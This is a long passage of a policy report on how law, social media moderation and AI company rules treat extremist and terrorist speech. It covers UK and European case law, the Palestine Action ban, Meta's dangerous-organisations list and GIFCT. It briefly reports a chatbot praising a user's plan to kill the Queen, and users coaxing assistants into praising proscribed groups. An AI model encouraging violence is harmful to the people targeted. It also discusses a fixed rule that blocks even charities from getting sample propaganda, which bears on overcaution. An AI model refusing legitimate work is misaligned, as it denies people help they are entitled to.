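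Two Turkish cases from 2003 are more instructive about nonviolent extremists. Müslüm Gündüz, the leader of a small Islamic sect, said on television that democracy was impious and that he wanted a state under sharia. Turkey sentenced him to two years in prison, and the Strasbourg court found that this violated Article 10, since defending sharia without calling for violence is not hate speech. But the court upheld the dissolution of the Welfare Party, which had led Turkey's government. It said that a party may campaign to change even the constitution if its means are lawful and democratic and the change is compatible with democratic principles. It found that the party's plans, which included separate legal systems for different religions, were incompatible with those principles, and that some of its leaders had left open the use of force. Someone who argues for theocracy therefore has much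 stronger legal protection than a party that is close to establishing one.

A 2017 European Union directive requires member states to criminalise public incitement to terrorism, including indirect incitement by glorifying attacks, if it is intentional and creates a danger that someone will act on it. A 2021 regulation requires online hosts to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order, and hosts that persistently fail to do so can be fined up to 4 per cent of their worldwide turnover. The regulation exempts material published for education, journalism, art or research, and its preamble says that "radical, polemic or controversial views" in public debate are not terrorist content. It applies to material that hosts store for users and make available to the public, so it does not cover a private exchange with an assistant unless the user posts the text publicly.

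### The United Kingdom

Britain is bound by the European Convention but uses more of the discretion it allows. The Terrorism Act 2000 defines terrorism as using or threatening certain kinds of action to influence a government or intimidate the public, for a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. These actions include serious violence against people and serious damage to property. The definition makes no exception for just causes, so the ANC's sabotage campaign would count as terrorism. In *R v Gul* (2013), the UK Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a student who had posted videos of insurgents attacking Western troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, but it expressed concern about how broad the definition was.

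The Terrorism Act 2006 makes it an offence to publish a statement that a reasonable person would probably understand as directly or indirectly encouraging terrorism, if the publisher intends that effect or is reckless about it. The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison. The statement need not refer to a particular attack, and nobody has to act on it. Indirect encouragement includes glorifying terrorism, but only if the audience could infer that they should copy the conduct today, so an essay admiring Nelson Mandela's armed struggle is safe. The test sentence may be an offence even though it names no time or place, because overthrowing a government by force is terrorism under the Terrorism Act 2000. Prosecution for a bare slogan is unlikely, because the Director of Public Prosecutions has to approve it.

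Other offences depend on proscription, the government's formal listing of a group as terrorist. It is a crime to belong to a proscribed group, to invite support for it or to display something in public that arouses reasonable suspicion that one supports it. As Tomkins (2026) recounts in *On ABJ*, Parliament also made it a crime in 2019 to express an opinion "supportive of a proscribed organisation" while reckless about whether this will encourage others to support the group. This offence carries a maximum sentence of 14 years.

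*R v ABJ* tested that offence. One defendant had given a speech in Brighton on 8 October 2023 in which she described the previous day's attacks on Israel as a victory. The other had stood outside Downing Street with a placard calling Hamas the vanguard of the resistance, and had declared his support for armed resistance through a loudhailer. Neither had yet stood trial. The UK Supreme Court held unanimously that the offence was compatible with Article 10, and set out what prosecutors must prove:

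1. The defendant expressed an opinion or belief.
2. In the circumstances, people would naturally and reasonably have understood it as supporting an organisation.
3. The defendant knew that it supported the organisation.
4. The organisation was proscribed at the time.
5. There was a risk that the opinion would encourage someone it was directed at to support the organisation.
6. The defendant knew of that risk.
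7. Taking the risk was unreasonable.

The defendant does not have to know that the group is proscribed. But sharing a group's aims does not amount to supporting it. Lord Reed, who gave the judgment, wrote that a person can support a united Ireland without supporting the IRA, or Palestinian statehood without supporting Hamas. He added that a responsible discussion placing the attacks of 7 October 2023 in historical context would not count as support, even if it made Hamas's actions more understandable. A professor who argued in a seminar for lifting a ban would also be unlikely to commit the offence.

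An assistant can apply this distinction for British users by explaining a proscribed group's grievances, history and aims without endorsing the group. The test sentence does not mention an organisation, so on its own it would not normally amount to this offence. It might if the speaker were holding a proscribed group's flag.

### The Palestine Action ban

The law's reach then depends on which groups the government proscribes. Palestine Action, founded in 2020, campaigned mainly against Elbit Systems, an Israeli-owned arms manufacturer, and companies that did business with it. Its activists broke into factories and smashed equipment. On 20 June 2025 three of them entered RAF Brize Norton, an air force base, and damaged two military planes with spray paint. The same day, the Home Secretary, Yvette Cooper, confirmed her decision to proscribe the group, and the ban took effect on 5 July.

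Cooper's officials had told her they knew of no earlier group proscribed for serious damage to property. They attributed three incidents of terrorism to Palestine Action, at factories in Glasgow, Kent and Bristol. Its co-founder Huda Ammori challenged the ban. Her lawyers have since argued that these were 3 of 385 actions over five years, The Jewish Chronicle reported in *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026).

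In February 2026 the High Court ruled that the ban was unlawful. It accepted that Palestine Action was not a nonviolent group, but held that its terrorist acts had not reached the level, scale and persistence needed to justify such a severe restriction on free speech and assembly. The judges also found that Cooper had not followed her own policy on when to proscribe a group. They left the ban in force while the government appealed, so people could still be arrested for supporting Palestine Action.

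In June, five Court of Appeal judges reversed that ruling in *Ammori v SSHD* (2026). They pointed to the group's covert cells, its escalating campaign and a manual that recommended sledgehammers and advised readers on avoiding detection. They concluded that these outweighed the rights of the many law-abiding people who wanted to hold placards, and the risk that others would be afraid to support the Palestinian cause at all. They gave considerable weight to the Home Secretary's judgment on national security, but rejected the government's argument that Article 17 removed all protection from people who supported the group. The legal commentator Green complained in *What the Palestine Action appeal decision tells us about terrorism law* that an already broad law now came with broad ministerial powers.

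The Supreme Court heard the case on 4 and 5 November 2026 and reserved judgment. Ammori had said she would argue that the ban disproportionately restricted free speech. But Israel National News, citing court records, reported that the judges had agreed to hear only whether Cooper had applied government policy correctly, and had refused permission to appeal on freedom of speech and association. If so, even a victory for Ammori would leave the Court of Appeal's reasoning on free speech largely intact.

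At the hearing, the government's lawyer argued that serious property damage can be terrorism even without violence or intent to endanger life. That standard is much broader than this report's definition of violence, which requires danger to people. Palestine Action is hard to classify under the narrower definition. Most of its actions damaged property, but government analysts concluded that activists had used violence and weapons against security guards and police in Bristol, and the Court of Appeal found a very real risk of injury to the public.

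People also disagree about whether the group respects the equal rights of others. Ammori's lawyer told the court that the group's objectives were in line with liberal democratic values. Two Jewish organisations, the Community Security Trust and the Jewish Leadership Council, said that activists had attacked Jewish charities and businesses. The Jewish Bloc, a group of Jewish organisations that campaign for Palestinians, replied that this misrepresented the evidence and confused opposition to Israel with antisemitism.

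Police had arrested more than 3,000 people since the ban by the time of the hearing, The Jewish Chronicle reported, including 27 outside the court on suspicion of displaying support for a proscribed organisation. Some of those who hold up placards may oppose the group's property damage, so an assistant that treated every supporter of a proscribed group as a violent extremist would misjudge them. It would still be right to warn a British user that displaying the placard risks prosecution, but it would need to check the current law first. If the Supreme Court quashes the ban, displaying the placard will become lawful, and a model that relies only on its training will keep giving the outdated warning.

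### International law

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, sets a standard for all these countries. Article 19 protects expression and allows restrictions only if a law provides for them and they are necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. The UN committee that monitors the treaty said in 2011 that governments must clearly define offences such as "encouragement of terrorism" and "extremist activity", as well as offences of praising, glorifying or justifying terrorism, so that they do not interfere with free expression more than necessary. Britain's 2006 offence uses almost the same wording as the offences that worried the committee.

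Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires governments to outlaw propaganda for war and any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that constitutes incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The United States ratified the treaty on condition that this article would not restrict speech that its constitution protects.

The rule on hatred does not cover the test sentence, because the sentence attacks a state rather than a national, racial or religious group. But the rule could cover the referendum campaigner's leaflet against a religious minority, because incitement to discrimination is enough even if nobody proposes violence. American law, by contrast, plainly protects the leaflet, while the test sentence, as a call to overthrow the state, comes closer to the limit.

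The Rabat Plan of Action, which experts convened by the UN human rights office adopted in Morocco in 2012, was designed to stop governments from using Article 20 against ordinary dissent. It sets out six factors for deciding whether speech is serious enough to be a crime. Here is how they might apply to the campaigner's leaflet:

| Factor | Less serious | More serious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context | A calm country with secure minorities | Recent attacks on the minority |
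| Speaker | An unknown citizen | A party leader or senior cleric |
| Intent | Wants to win a debate | Wants readers to turn on their neighbours |
| Content and form | Argues about the law of citizenship | Calls the minority vermin |
| Extent | Fifty copies | A national broadcast |
| Likelihood of harm, including imminence | Readers will probably ignore it | Readers could soon act on it |

Under the Rabat Plan, recklessness is not enough for an Article 20 offence, so prosecutors must prove more than they would for Britain's offence of supporting a proscribed group. The plan also distinguishes three kinds of speech: speech that is criminal, speech that might justify a civil penalty, and speech that deserves no penalty but still raises concerns about tolerance and respect. Much of what nonviolent extremists say belongs in the third group, which governments should not punish but an assistant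 can still argue with.

Four of the six factors are hard for an assistant to judge. It can read the content and often knows something about the political context, but it usually doesn't know who the user is, what they intend, how many people will see the text or how those people will react.

### Is an assistant's output speech, and whose?

All these rules concern people who address other people, so they fit a conversation with an assistant badly. A user who types the test sentence into a chat window has not published it to anyone. *Brandenburg* requires an audience that might act, and the British offence of supporting a proscribed group requires a "person to whom the expression is directed", which in law a chatbot is not. Most of the offences described above therefore do not apply until the user shows the text to somebody else.

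An important exception in Britain is section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000, which makes it a crime to collect or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist, or to view it online, without a reasonable excuse such as journalism or academic research. A user who obtains bomb-making instructions from an assistant may therefore commit an offence even without showing them to anyone.

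The assistant's replies do reach a person, but incitement and encouragement depend on somebody's state of mind. Jonathan Hall, the British terrorism reviewer, pointed out in 2024 that only human beings can commit terrorism offences, and that it is hard to say who would be legally responsible for a chatbot's statements encouraging terrorism.

American courts have mainly asked whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the claim. In May 2025 the federal judge, Anne Conway, said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage" (WUFT, 2025), but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive it. The parties agreed to settle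 in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

Garcia's lawyers argued that output is not speech unless it reflects a human intention to communicate. According to the National Constitution Center, they cited an earlier case in which the court doubted that Blackie, a talking cat, had free-speech rights. The free-speech organisation FIRE, in its case page on *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, criticised Conway's analysis as cursory and said that courts had rejected similar claims against other media for decades. Other judges may agree with FIRE. The law firm Davis+Gilbert contrasts Conway's ruling with one by a Georgia state court, which suggested that chatbot output could be expressive speech.

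*AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues that AI output is speech, not conduct, mainly because treating it as conduct would let the government decide what AI systems may say. This is a serious concern for political content. If output had no protection, a state could forbid assistants from explaining communism or criticising its governor.

But protecting political discussion does not require treating a chatbot as a speaker. There are at least three people or companies whose rights could be at stake:

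- **The user as author.** Someone who asks an assistant for help with a leaflet and then hands it out is exercising their own freedom of speech, as they would be if a friend had helped.
- **The user as reader.** In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans send in a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. It relied on the readers' rights and did not need to decide whether the foreign publishers had any.
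- **The provider.** A company that trains a model to favour some answers over others resembles an editor. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about what to show as expressive. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, however, wondered whether that would still hold if a company left the choices to an AI system.

The reader's right is the most secure basis for political conversation because it doesn't depend on what a language model is. It is also the basis Conway accepted.

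Even if courts decide that AI output is speech, they will not protect all of it. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which the murderer had followed closely. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book. An AI provider would not concede that, so a plaintiff would have to show fault another way.

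In one such lawsuit, now under way, a widow says that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. In October 2026 the widow replied that OpenAI could not use the First Amendment as a defense, Law360 also reported. A ruling against OpenAI would affect practical help with violence far more than political argument.

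In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided an Islamic State attack merely by letting the group's supporters use their platforms. The ruling is somewhat reassuring for AI providers, but a court might see them as more closely involved because an assistant writes its own replies rather than carrying other people's posts, as the social media companies did.

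### The gap in Britain's Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, including content that amounts to a terrorism offence. Parliament wrote it mainly for social media and search engines, so it covers a chatbot that searches the internet or lets users share its output with one another, but not a chatbot without either feature. In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism, urged the government to close this gap.

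The gap has already limited enforcement. Ofcom, the regulator, opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, but it could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport gave this example in *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), published in December. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 had already given ministers the power to extend the rules. The government is consulting until 26 January 2027 on which services to include and what to require of them, and ministers intend to put regulations before Parliament later that year. Ofcom could then fine a provider up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

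The announcement focuses on child sexual abuse material and encouragement of suicide. Extending the illegal-content duties to terrorism offences would be harder, because those offences depend on what a speaker knows or intends. For content from a bot, the Act requires providers to consider the state of mind of whoever controls it. That test works for a propagandist running a thousand fake accounts, but it works badly when a user coaxes an assistant into praising a proscribed group and nobody at the company knows about it or wants it.

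Dukić and colleagues want regulators to address harm that builds up over a long conversation as well as single illegal replies. A chatbot could strengthen somebody's hatred over several weeks without writing an illegal sentence. But a rule against that would also restrict lawful speech, and regulators would have to explain how a provider should distinguish such a conversation from a long political discussion.

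### What providers may forbid

Free-speech rights protect people from governments. The First Amendment restricts Congress and, through later rulings, every other level of American government. Article 10 of the European Convention protects expression from "interference by public authority". A private provider may therefore bar its assistant from discussing revolution at all, and an American user would have no constitutional claim against it. This changes if officials coerce the provider into doing so.

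Providers' freedom to be stricter than the law matters because courts set their thresholds to decide when a state may punish someone. *Brandenburg* protects the Klan leader's speech because imprisoning people for their opinions is dangerous, and the judges did not suggest that anyone should help him write it. A provider can decline to produce a leaflet calling a minority vermin even where publishing it is lawful.

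But the reasons for protecting offensive speech from governments also apply in part to AI providers. A few companies now answer political questions for much of the world, so a person they refuse has fewer alternatives than someone turned away by a pamphlet printer. If all of them refused to help with any speech that was a crime somewhere, a student in Ohio could not get their help with an essay defending Palestine Action because a British minister had proscribed the group.

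## How social media companies drew the line

Social media companies were also free to forbid lawful speech, and they had to decide how to use that freedom years before anyone wrote rules for an AI assistant. They tried three kinds of rule. A list names groups and people whom users may not support. A content rule forbids certain statements, whoever makes them. A conduct rule covers what an account does, such as posing as somebody else, and can apply regardless of the account's politics.

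Most large platforms combine all three. The best-documented case is Meta's Dangerous Organizations and Individuals policy, which covers Facebook and Instagram. The policy began as a list, and Meta has since added more detailed rules about content, partly because the list led it to remove more speech than it intended.

### The leaked list

In 2012, when Congress and the United Nations were worried about terrorist recruitment online, Facebook banned organisations with a record of terrorism or violent crime. By 2021 it had a secret list of more than 4,000 people and groups, a copy of which The Intercept published in *Revealed*. Nobody on the list could have an account, and no user could claim to belong to a listed group. What everyone else could say about a group depended on its tier. The table compares the 2021 tiers with the current ones, which Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals*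 sets out in public:

| Tier | Groups in 2021 | What other users could say in 2021 | Rule now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Terrorist, hate and criminal groups | No praise or support, even for peaceful acts | No glorification or support, and no unclear references |
| 2 | Rebels who fight governments rather than civilians | Praise for nonviolent acts only | No glorification or material support |
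| 3 | Militias, and groups that repeatedly use hate speech or seem close to violence | Anything | No separate tier; such groups can fall under Tier 2 |

Facebook defined praise broadly, telling moderators to remove anything that "seeks to make others think more positively" about a Tier 1 group. Users could say that a listed person was not a threat, but they could not express support for someone they believed Facebook had listed by mistake. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal institute, pointed out that a television commentator could praise the Taliban's promise of an inclusive government but a Facebook user could not. One moderator told The Intercept that sharing a photo of the actor who plays Hitler in the satirical film *Jojo Rabbit* would get a user banned.

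A list of names appeals to a company with billions of users because moderators only have to check whether a name is on it. But a company that borrows names from someone else's list also adopts the purposes for which that list was compiled. Nearly 1,000 of Facebook's terrorism entries came from a US Treasury sanctions list, which the government uses against foreign adversaries. As a result, Facebook put the Iran Tractor Manufacturing Company in the same tier as al-Shabab, the Somali jihadist group. Facebook also listed more than 200 musical acts and a dead 14-year-old Kashmiri child soldier.

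Critics said Facebook's list was biased. Terrorism entries made up 70 per cent of Tier 1, and most of them were Middle Eastern or South Asian. The criminal groups were mainly Black and Latino. Hundreds of American militias, almost entirely white, were in Tier 3, where users could praise them freely. Facebook replied that its definition of terrorism took no account of religion, region or ideology, and that it had banned more than 250 white supremacist groups, while the UN, the EU and five Western governments had together listed only 13.

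The list's ethnic make-up does not prove bias, because some movements commit more violence than others. The leniency towards militias is better evidence, because American intelligence officials concluded that year that militias posed the most lethal domestic threat. Meta has since addressed part of this complaint by banning glorification of Tier 2 groups, which can include militias.

American law did not require Facebook to ban praise, because the law against material support does not cover independent advocacy. An article in Just Security, an online law journal, argued that Facebook could fix the harm its lists caused only if it admitted it chose the names itself.

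Lists also go out of date. The Syrian rebel group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham was still on the American terrorist list when it overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and stayed there for another seven months. The digital rights group EFF complained that Facebook's list made it hard for people to discuss groups that may play major roles in their own governments.

The problem is worse in wartime. Meta set up the Oversight Board, a body of outside experts, to review its decisions, and some people propose it as a model for governing AI. In a decision about Syria, the Oversight Board (2025) said that civilians in a fast-moving conflict use social media to share information that can keep people safe. It asked Meta to consider how banning people from relaying a listed group's messages affects civilians' protection.

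### From "praise" to "glorification"

The Intercept (2023) reported that Meta loosened the policy in 2023 and admitted internally that it had censored more speech than it meant to. That December, Meta replaced the ban on praise with a ban on "glorification", which covers justifying a listed group's violence or hatred, celebrating it as an achievement, or wishing to join the group or be the attacker. Users may report on listed groups, discuss them neutrally or condemn them. Meta also says that its rules do not forbid "peaceful advocacy for particular political outcomes", so a user can argue for an independent Kashmir without breaking them.

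The new rule comes closer to separating violent from peaceful politics, but moderators can still misapply it. Meta gives "Hizbul Mujahideen is winning the war for a free and independent Kashmir" as an example of glorification. A supporter of that armed group might write this sentence, but so might a military analyst who dislikes the group. When Meta can't tell what a user intends, it removes the post by default.

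Meta also bans support for Nazism, white supremacy, white nationalism and white separatism, whether or not the user favours violence. Someone who wants a separate white state but would pursue it only by voting is a nonviolent extremist by the definitions used here, and Meta removes their posts supporting that goal. The ban doesn't cover any religious ideology or other ethnic nationalism, so Meta would remove posts peacefully campaigning for a theocracy that takes citizenship from unbelievers only if they broke another rule. The ban is easy to defend on historical grounds, but it does not treat all nonviolent extremists alike.

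### The word "shaheed"

For years Meta treated the Arabic word "shaheed" as praise in itself. Translators usually render it as "martyr", but people also use it for someone who died in an accident, a natural disaster or a war, and in some Muslim communities it is a personal name. Meta removed every post it found, including news reports, that applied the word to anyone on its list, and each removal brought the user closer to a suspension. It told the Oversight Board that "shaheed" probably caused more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. Its staff had tried since 2020 to agree on a better rule and failed, so in February 2023 Meta asked the Board for advice.

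The Board answered in March 2024 in *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as "Shaheed"*. It found the blanket ban disproportionate and recommended removing such posts only if they broke another rule or contained one of three signals of violence:

- a picture of a weapon
- a statement of intent to use or carry a weapon, or a call to do so
- a reference to an attack that Meta has designated

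Meta should leave up news reports, neutral discussion and condemnation even when they contain one of these signals. The Board left out three of the six signals Meta had proposed, including military language and references to arson or looting.

Meta then tested the Board's shorter list of three signals on real posts. In July 2024 it announced in *PAO on the treatment of the term "shaheed"* that these signals caught the most potentially harmful content, and it agreed to adopt them. According to the Oversight Board, Meta accepted five of its seven recommendations in full and the other two in part. But Meta refused to publish even the number of names in each tier, arguing that people could misinterpret the totals. It also said it would not consider delisting any group that the US government still designated as terrorist, so a US designation can keep a group on the list even if Meta's staff no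 longer consider it dangerous. SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights organisation, called the response vague and complained that the list remained secret.

After the change, the Board's researchers found 19.5 per cent more daily posts containing "shaheed" among those with over 50,000 views, as Meta reported in *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025). This suggests the old rule had suppressed a good deal of widely read speech. The increase does not show how much of the new speech praised attackers, which the old rule was supposed to prevent.

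### Meta's changes in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 Meta rewrote its separate rules on hate speech, which affect many nonviolent extremists. Schneider (2025), in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, compared the versions and found that Meta had deleted every mention of offline violence that hate speech might cause. Meta also explicitly allowed users to call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation. It kept its ban on glorifying listed groups.

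In March 2026 Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it would remove content about QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, and antifa, a loose antifascist movement, when a post also contained "content-level threat signals". It did not explain these signals. Internal documents described in The Intercept's *Facebook and Instagram Tighten Censorship Rules for Saying "Antifa"* (2026) list some sensible ones, such as a statement about bringing a weapon to an event. They also list military language, references to arson or vandalism, and references to past violence, including historic wars. Taken literally, these rules would let Meta penalise a post that compares antifa with the soldiers who fought the Nazis.

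In 2024, Meta accepted the Oversight Board's advice not to use military language or references to arson as signals when moderating the word "shaheed". Two years later, it adopted similar signals for "antifa". The Intercept connects the change to President Trump, who signed an order in September 2025 designating antifa as a domestic terrorist organisation. Meta did not answer when the site asked whether it had discussed the rule with his administration. The rule also covers QAnon, a right-wing movement, so it does not single out the left.

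Meta still makes many mistakes when it enforces its rules. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put enforcement precision in the first half of 2026 at about 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram, which implies that about one action in eleven or twelve was wrong. An earlier report said that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of everything people posted in a quarter, but people post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, so that figure would allow more than a hundred million mistakes. These figures cover all of Meta's rules. Meta does not publish its accuracy on dangerous organisations by language, although the "shaheed" case suggests that Arabic speakers suffered more than most.

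Meta also misses content that plainly breaks its rules. The Anti-Defamation League found at least 23 accounts spreading Islamic State and al-Qaeda propaganda on Meta's platforms, according to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found that threats of violence and hate speech against American lawmakers rose fourfold after the 2025 changes, according to Ynet News' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. Meta questioned the center's conclusions. Both organisations campaign for stricter moderation, but leaving up an account that openly promotes the Islamic State is a clear failure by Meta's own standards.

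### Christchurch and the shared database

On 15 March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 Muslims at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. The company said it removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours. Two months later New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought governments and technology companies together in Paris to adopt the Christchurch Call, a voluntary agreement to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. Eight companies, 17 governments and the European Commission joined at the start, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The foundation that continues this work has since produced a benchmark for chatbots.

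The companies promised to prevent people from uploading terrorist and violent extremist content and to remove it immediately and permanently, while respecting human rights and letting users appeal. They also promised to reduce the risks of livestreaming and to check whether their algorithms steered people towards extremist material. The Christchurch Call does not define "terrorist and violent extremist content", so each company could keep using its own definition. The digital rights group Access Now complained that the organisers had written the text behind closed doors and met civil society groups in Paris only a day before releasing it (*Access Now highlights positive elements & shortcomings of Christchurch call*, 2019).

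The main tool for keeping these promises is a database run by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which four companies, including Facebook and Twitter, founded in 2017. When a member finds a terrorist video, it adds a hash of the video to the database. A hash is a numerical fingerprint from which nobody can reconstruct the video. Other members calculate hashes for what their users upload and look for matches. Each company decides what to do about a match under its own rules, so removal is not automatic.

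GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) puts the total at about 2.4 million hashes, which represent about 408,000 distinct items. Nearly all are images and videos, and only about 200 are texts. At first members could add only material from groups and people on the UN's al-Qaeda and Islamic State sanctions list. The Christchurch gunman belonged to no listed group, so in 2019 GIFCT began to accept footage that attackers made of their own violence. It later added manifestos and propaganda documents. Most hashes now have a label for the behaviour involved, and about three-quarters of these labels are for glorifying terrorist acts.

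A hash identifies an image or video but does not show why somebody posted it. A clip of an execution can be propaganda when a recruiter uploads it and evidence when a human rights lawyer does. YouTube's own automated tools, which are separate from the GIFCT database, wrongly removed large numbers of videos that Syrians had posted to document war crimes. According to a news report carried by SpaceWar, the Syrian Archive, which preserves such footage, has helped restore more than 650,000 YouTube videos removed since 2017, only a fraction of what YouTube deleted. Losing such videos can harm prosecutions. EFF's *Documentation of War Crimes Disappeared by Automated Tools* describes how the International Criminal Court supported an arrest warrant over crimes in Libya with videos that the archive had found.

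A shared database could spread one company's mistake to many others. GIFCT lets members comment on each other's hashes to catch errors, and nearly all the comments so far agree with the original label. But members have commented on only about 2 per cent of the hashes, which is too few to establish how accurate the other labels are.

### Rules about conduct

Platforms avoid some of these problems when they judge an account by what it does rather than the opinions it posts. In late 2025 Meta removed an Iranian network that posted criticism of Israel and American foreign policy. Any user may express such opinions, but this network published them through invented people, including fake political scientists, and spread them with other fake accounts. Meta could remove it without deciding whether the opinions were extreme.

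Meta extended this approach to a domestic political movement in September 2021, when it announced action against "new types of harmful networks". It removed accounts run by people in Querdenken, a German movement against pandemic restrictions, because they had worked together to break its rules repeatedly. It did not ban everything the movement's supporters posted. Meta now also reports on terrorist networks, and its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) covers groups in Pakistan, Afghanistan, Syria, Iraq and Colombia.

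These rules work best against organised deception. They would not have stopped the Christchurch gunman, who streamed the attack himself. Outsiders also find them hard to check, because only the company holds the login records and other data used as evidence. A genuine campaign whose members all post the same slogan on the same day can look much like a fake one, and its organisers would have trouble proving that it was real.

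### Does removal reduce a group's reach?

Most studies suggest that removing people works, although some of those removed become more extreme elsewhere. In 2015 Reddit closed several abusive forums, including one devoted to racism against Black people. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) found that many of the forums' users left the site and that those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80 per cent. The forums they moved to on Reddit did not become noticeably more hateful, but the study could not follow people who left Reddit.

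*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2021), by Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, follows two communities that set up their own websites after Reddit restricted or banned their forums. One was made up of Donald Trump's supporters and the other of "incels", men who resent women for rejecting them. The new sites had fewer active users and attracted fewer newcomers, but the Trump supporters who moved used more hostile language and showed more signs of radicalisation. *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks* (2021), by Ali, Saeed and colleagues, similarly reports that people who moved to the lightly moderated network Gab after Twitter or Reddit suspended them posted more, and more abusively, to a smaller potential audience.

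*Disrupting Hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023), by two Meta researchers, is the closest test of the company's own policy. It examines six occasions when Facebook removed the known members of a banned hate organisation, and measures the effect on the organisation's remaining audience. On average, that audience saw and posted less hateful content afterwards. Those closest to the organisation reacted angrily at first but lost interest over time. Meta had a stake in this result, and the study could not observe what the same people did on other sites.

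None of these studies measured violence. If a ban keeps thousands of casual readers away from a group but drives twenty committed members into a private channel, the group's reach falls but the danger might rise. That worry is reasonable given the evidence on how people turn to violence. For a company whose main problem is a large public audience, these findings are still a fairly good case for removing violent groups.

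### What carries over to an assistant

An assistant needs to know which groups governments have banned, because users can break the law by working with them. But Meta's experience suggests that a list of banned groups is a poor guide to what an assistant may discuss. A student who asks whether Hizbul Mujahideen is winning in Kashmir should get an answer, even if Meta's moderators might delete a post that said the same thing. A model trained to treat particular words as warning signs would repeat the "shaheed" mistake, and people who write in Arabic would probably be the worst affected again.

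A platform hosts what people say to an audience, and usually it can only leave a post up, show it to fewer people or take it down. An assistant writes the words itself, in private, and can ask questions and argue. Three consequences of this favour a stricter rule than a platform's:

- **The provider's system does the work.** Someone who posts a recruitment poster on Facebook had to make it first. An assistant that makes one supplies skill and labour that the group may lack.
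- **Other companies can't easily catch the result.** The GIFCT database finds copies of known images and videos. An assistant can word the same leaflet in a thousand ways, none of which will match anything, so the best time to stop it is before the assistant writes it. Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025, but the database will do little about new text.
- **Nobody else is present.** Other users can contradict a public post or report it. Jaswant Singh Chail's chatbot praised his plan to kill the Queen in private, where nobody could object.

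Other differences favour a looser rule for assistants. A private question has no audience, so refusing to answer it does not reduce a group's reach, which was the main benefit found in the deplatforming studies. An assistant also has less reason to treat unclear intent as bad intent. Meta removes ambiguous posts because it cannot ask millions of people what they meant, while an assistant can ask with one more message. Users can lie, so asking helps more with a badly worded question than with a determined attacker. An assistant can also disagree with a user, correct a false claim or add the history that a slogan leaves out, all without ending the conversation.

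On balance, an assistant should let people discuss more than Meta does but be stricter about what it makes for them to distribute. Suppose Meta has designated the attack on the government office as a terrorist attack. Meta would then remove a post saying the attack was justified, while an assistant can ask why the user thinks so and argue back. If the user then wants a poster celebrating the attacker, the assistant should decline, even if Meta had never designated the attack and would leave the poster up.

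Rules about conduct need fewer changes to apply to AI assistants, because an assistant can now run accounts as well as write posts for them. Fifty posts criticising American foreign policy are ordinary political speech, but an assistant that wrote them in the voices of fifty invented political scientists would be building the kind of network that Meta removed.

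## Writing the rule: what AI companies' policies say

A provider that wants its assistant to discuss extremism freely but not to produce propaganda has to say so in both its model specification and its usage policy. The usage policy also covers what customers do with the answers, which the model can't detect. For example, a customer could use a harmless street map to plan an attack.

### OpenAI and "extremist agendas"

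The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives each instruction a level of authority, the highest being "root". Neither users nor developers building on the model can override a root rule, but most other instructions are defaults that people can change. If two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing.

OpenAI's rule on extremism is one of its fixed rules. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists it among the top-level rules of February 2025 as "Do not contribute to extremist agendas that promote violence." The model must not produce anything that praises, endorses or aids such an agenda, but it may discuss extremism factually or critically.

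The 2025 text illustrates this with examples. In one, a user who is fed up with the government asks how to join a militant group. OpenAI wants the model to acknowledge the frustration, decline to help with violence and offer to talk about safer ways to act, without passing judgment. In another, someone asks for recruitment propaganda to use in research, and the model should explain how such propaganda works instead of writing any. Because the rule is fixed, even a charity that trains teachers to recognise recruitment posts can't get the model to write samples.

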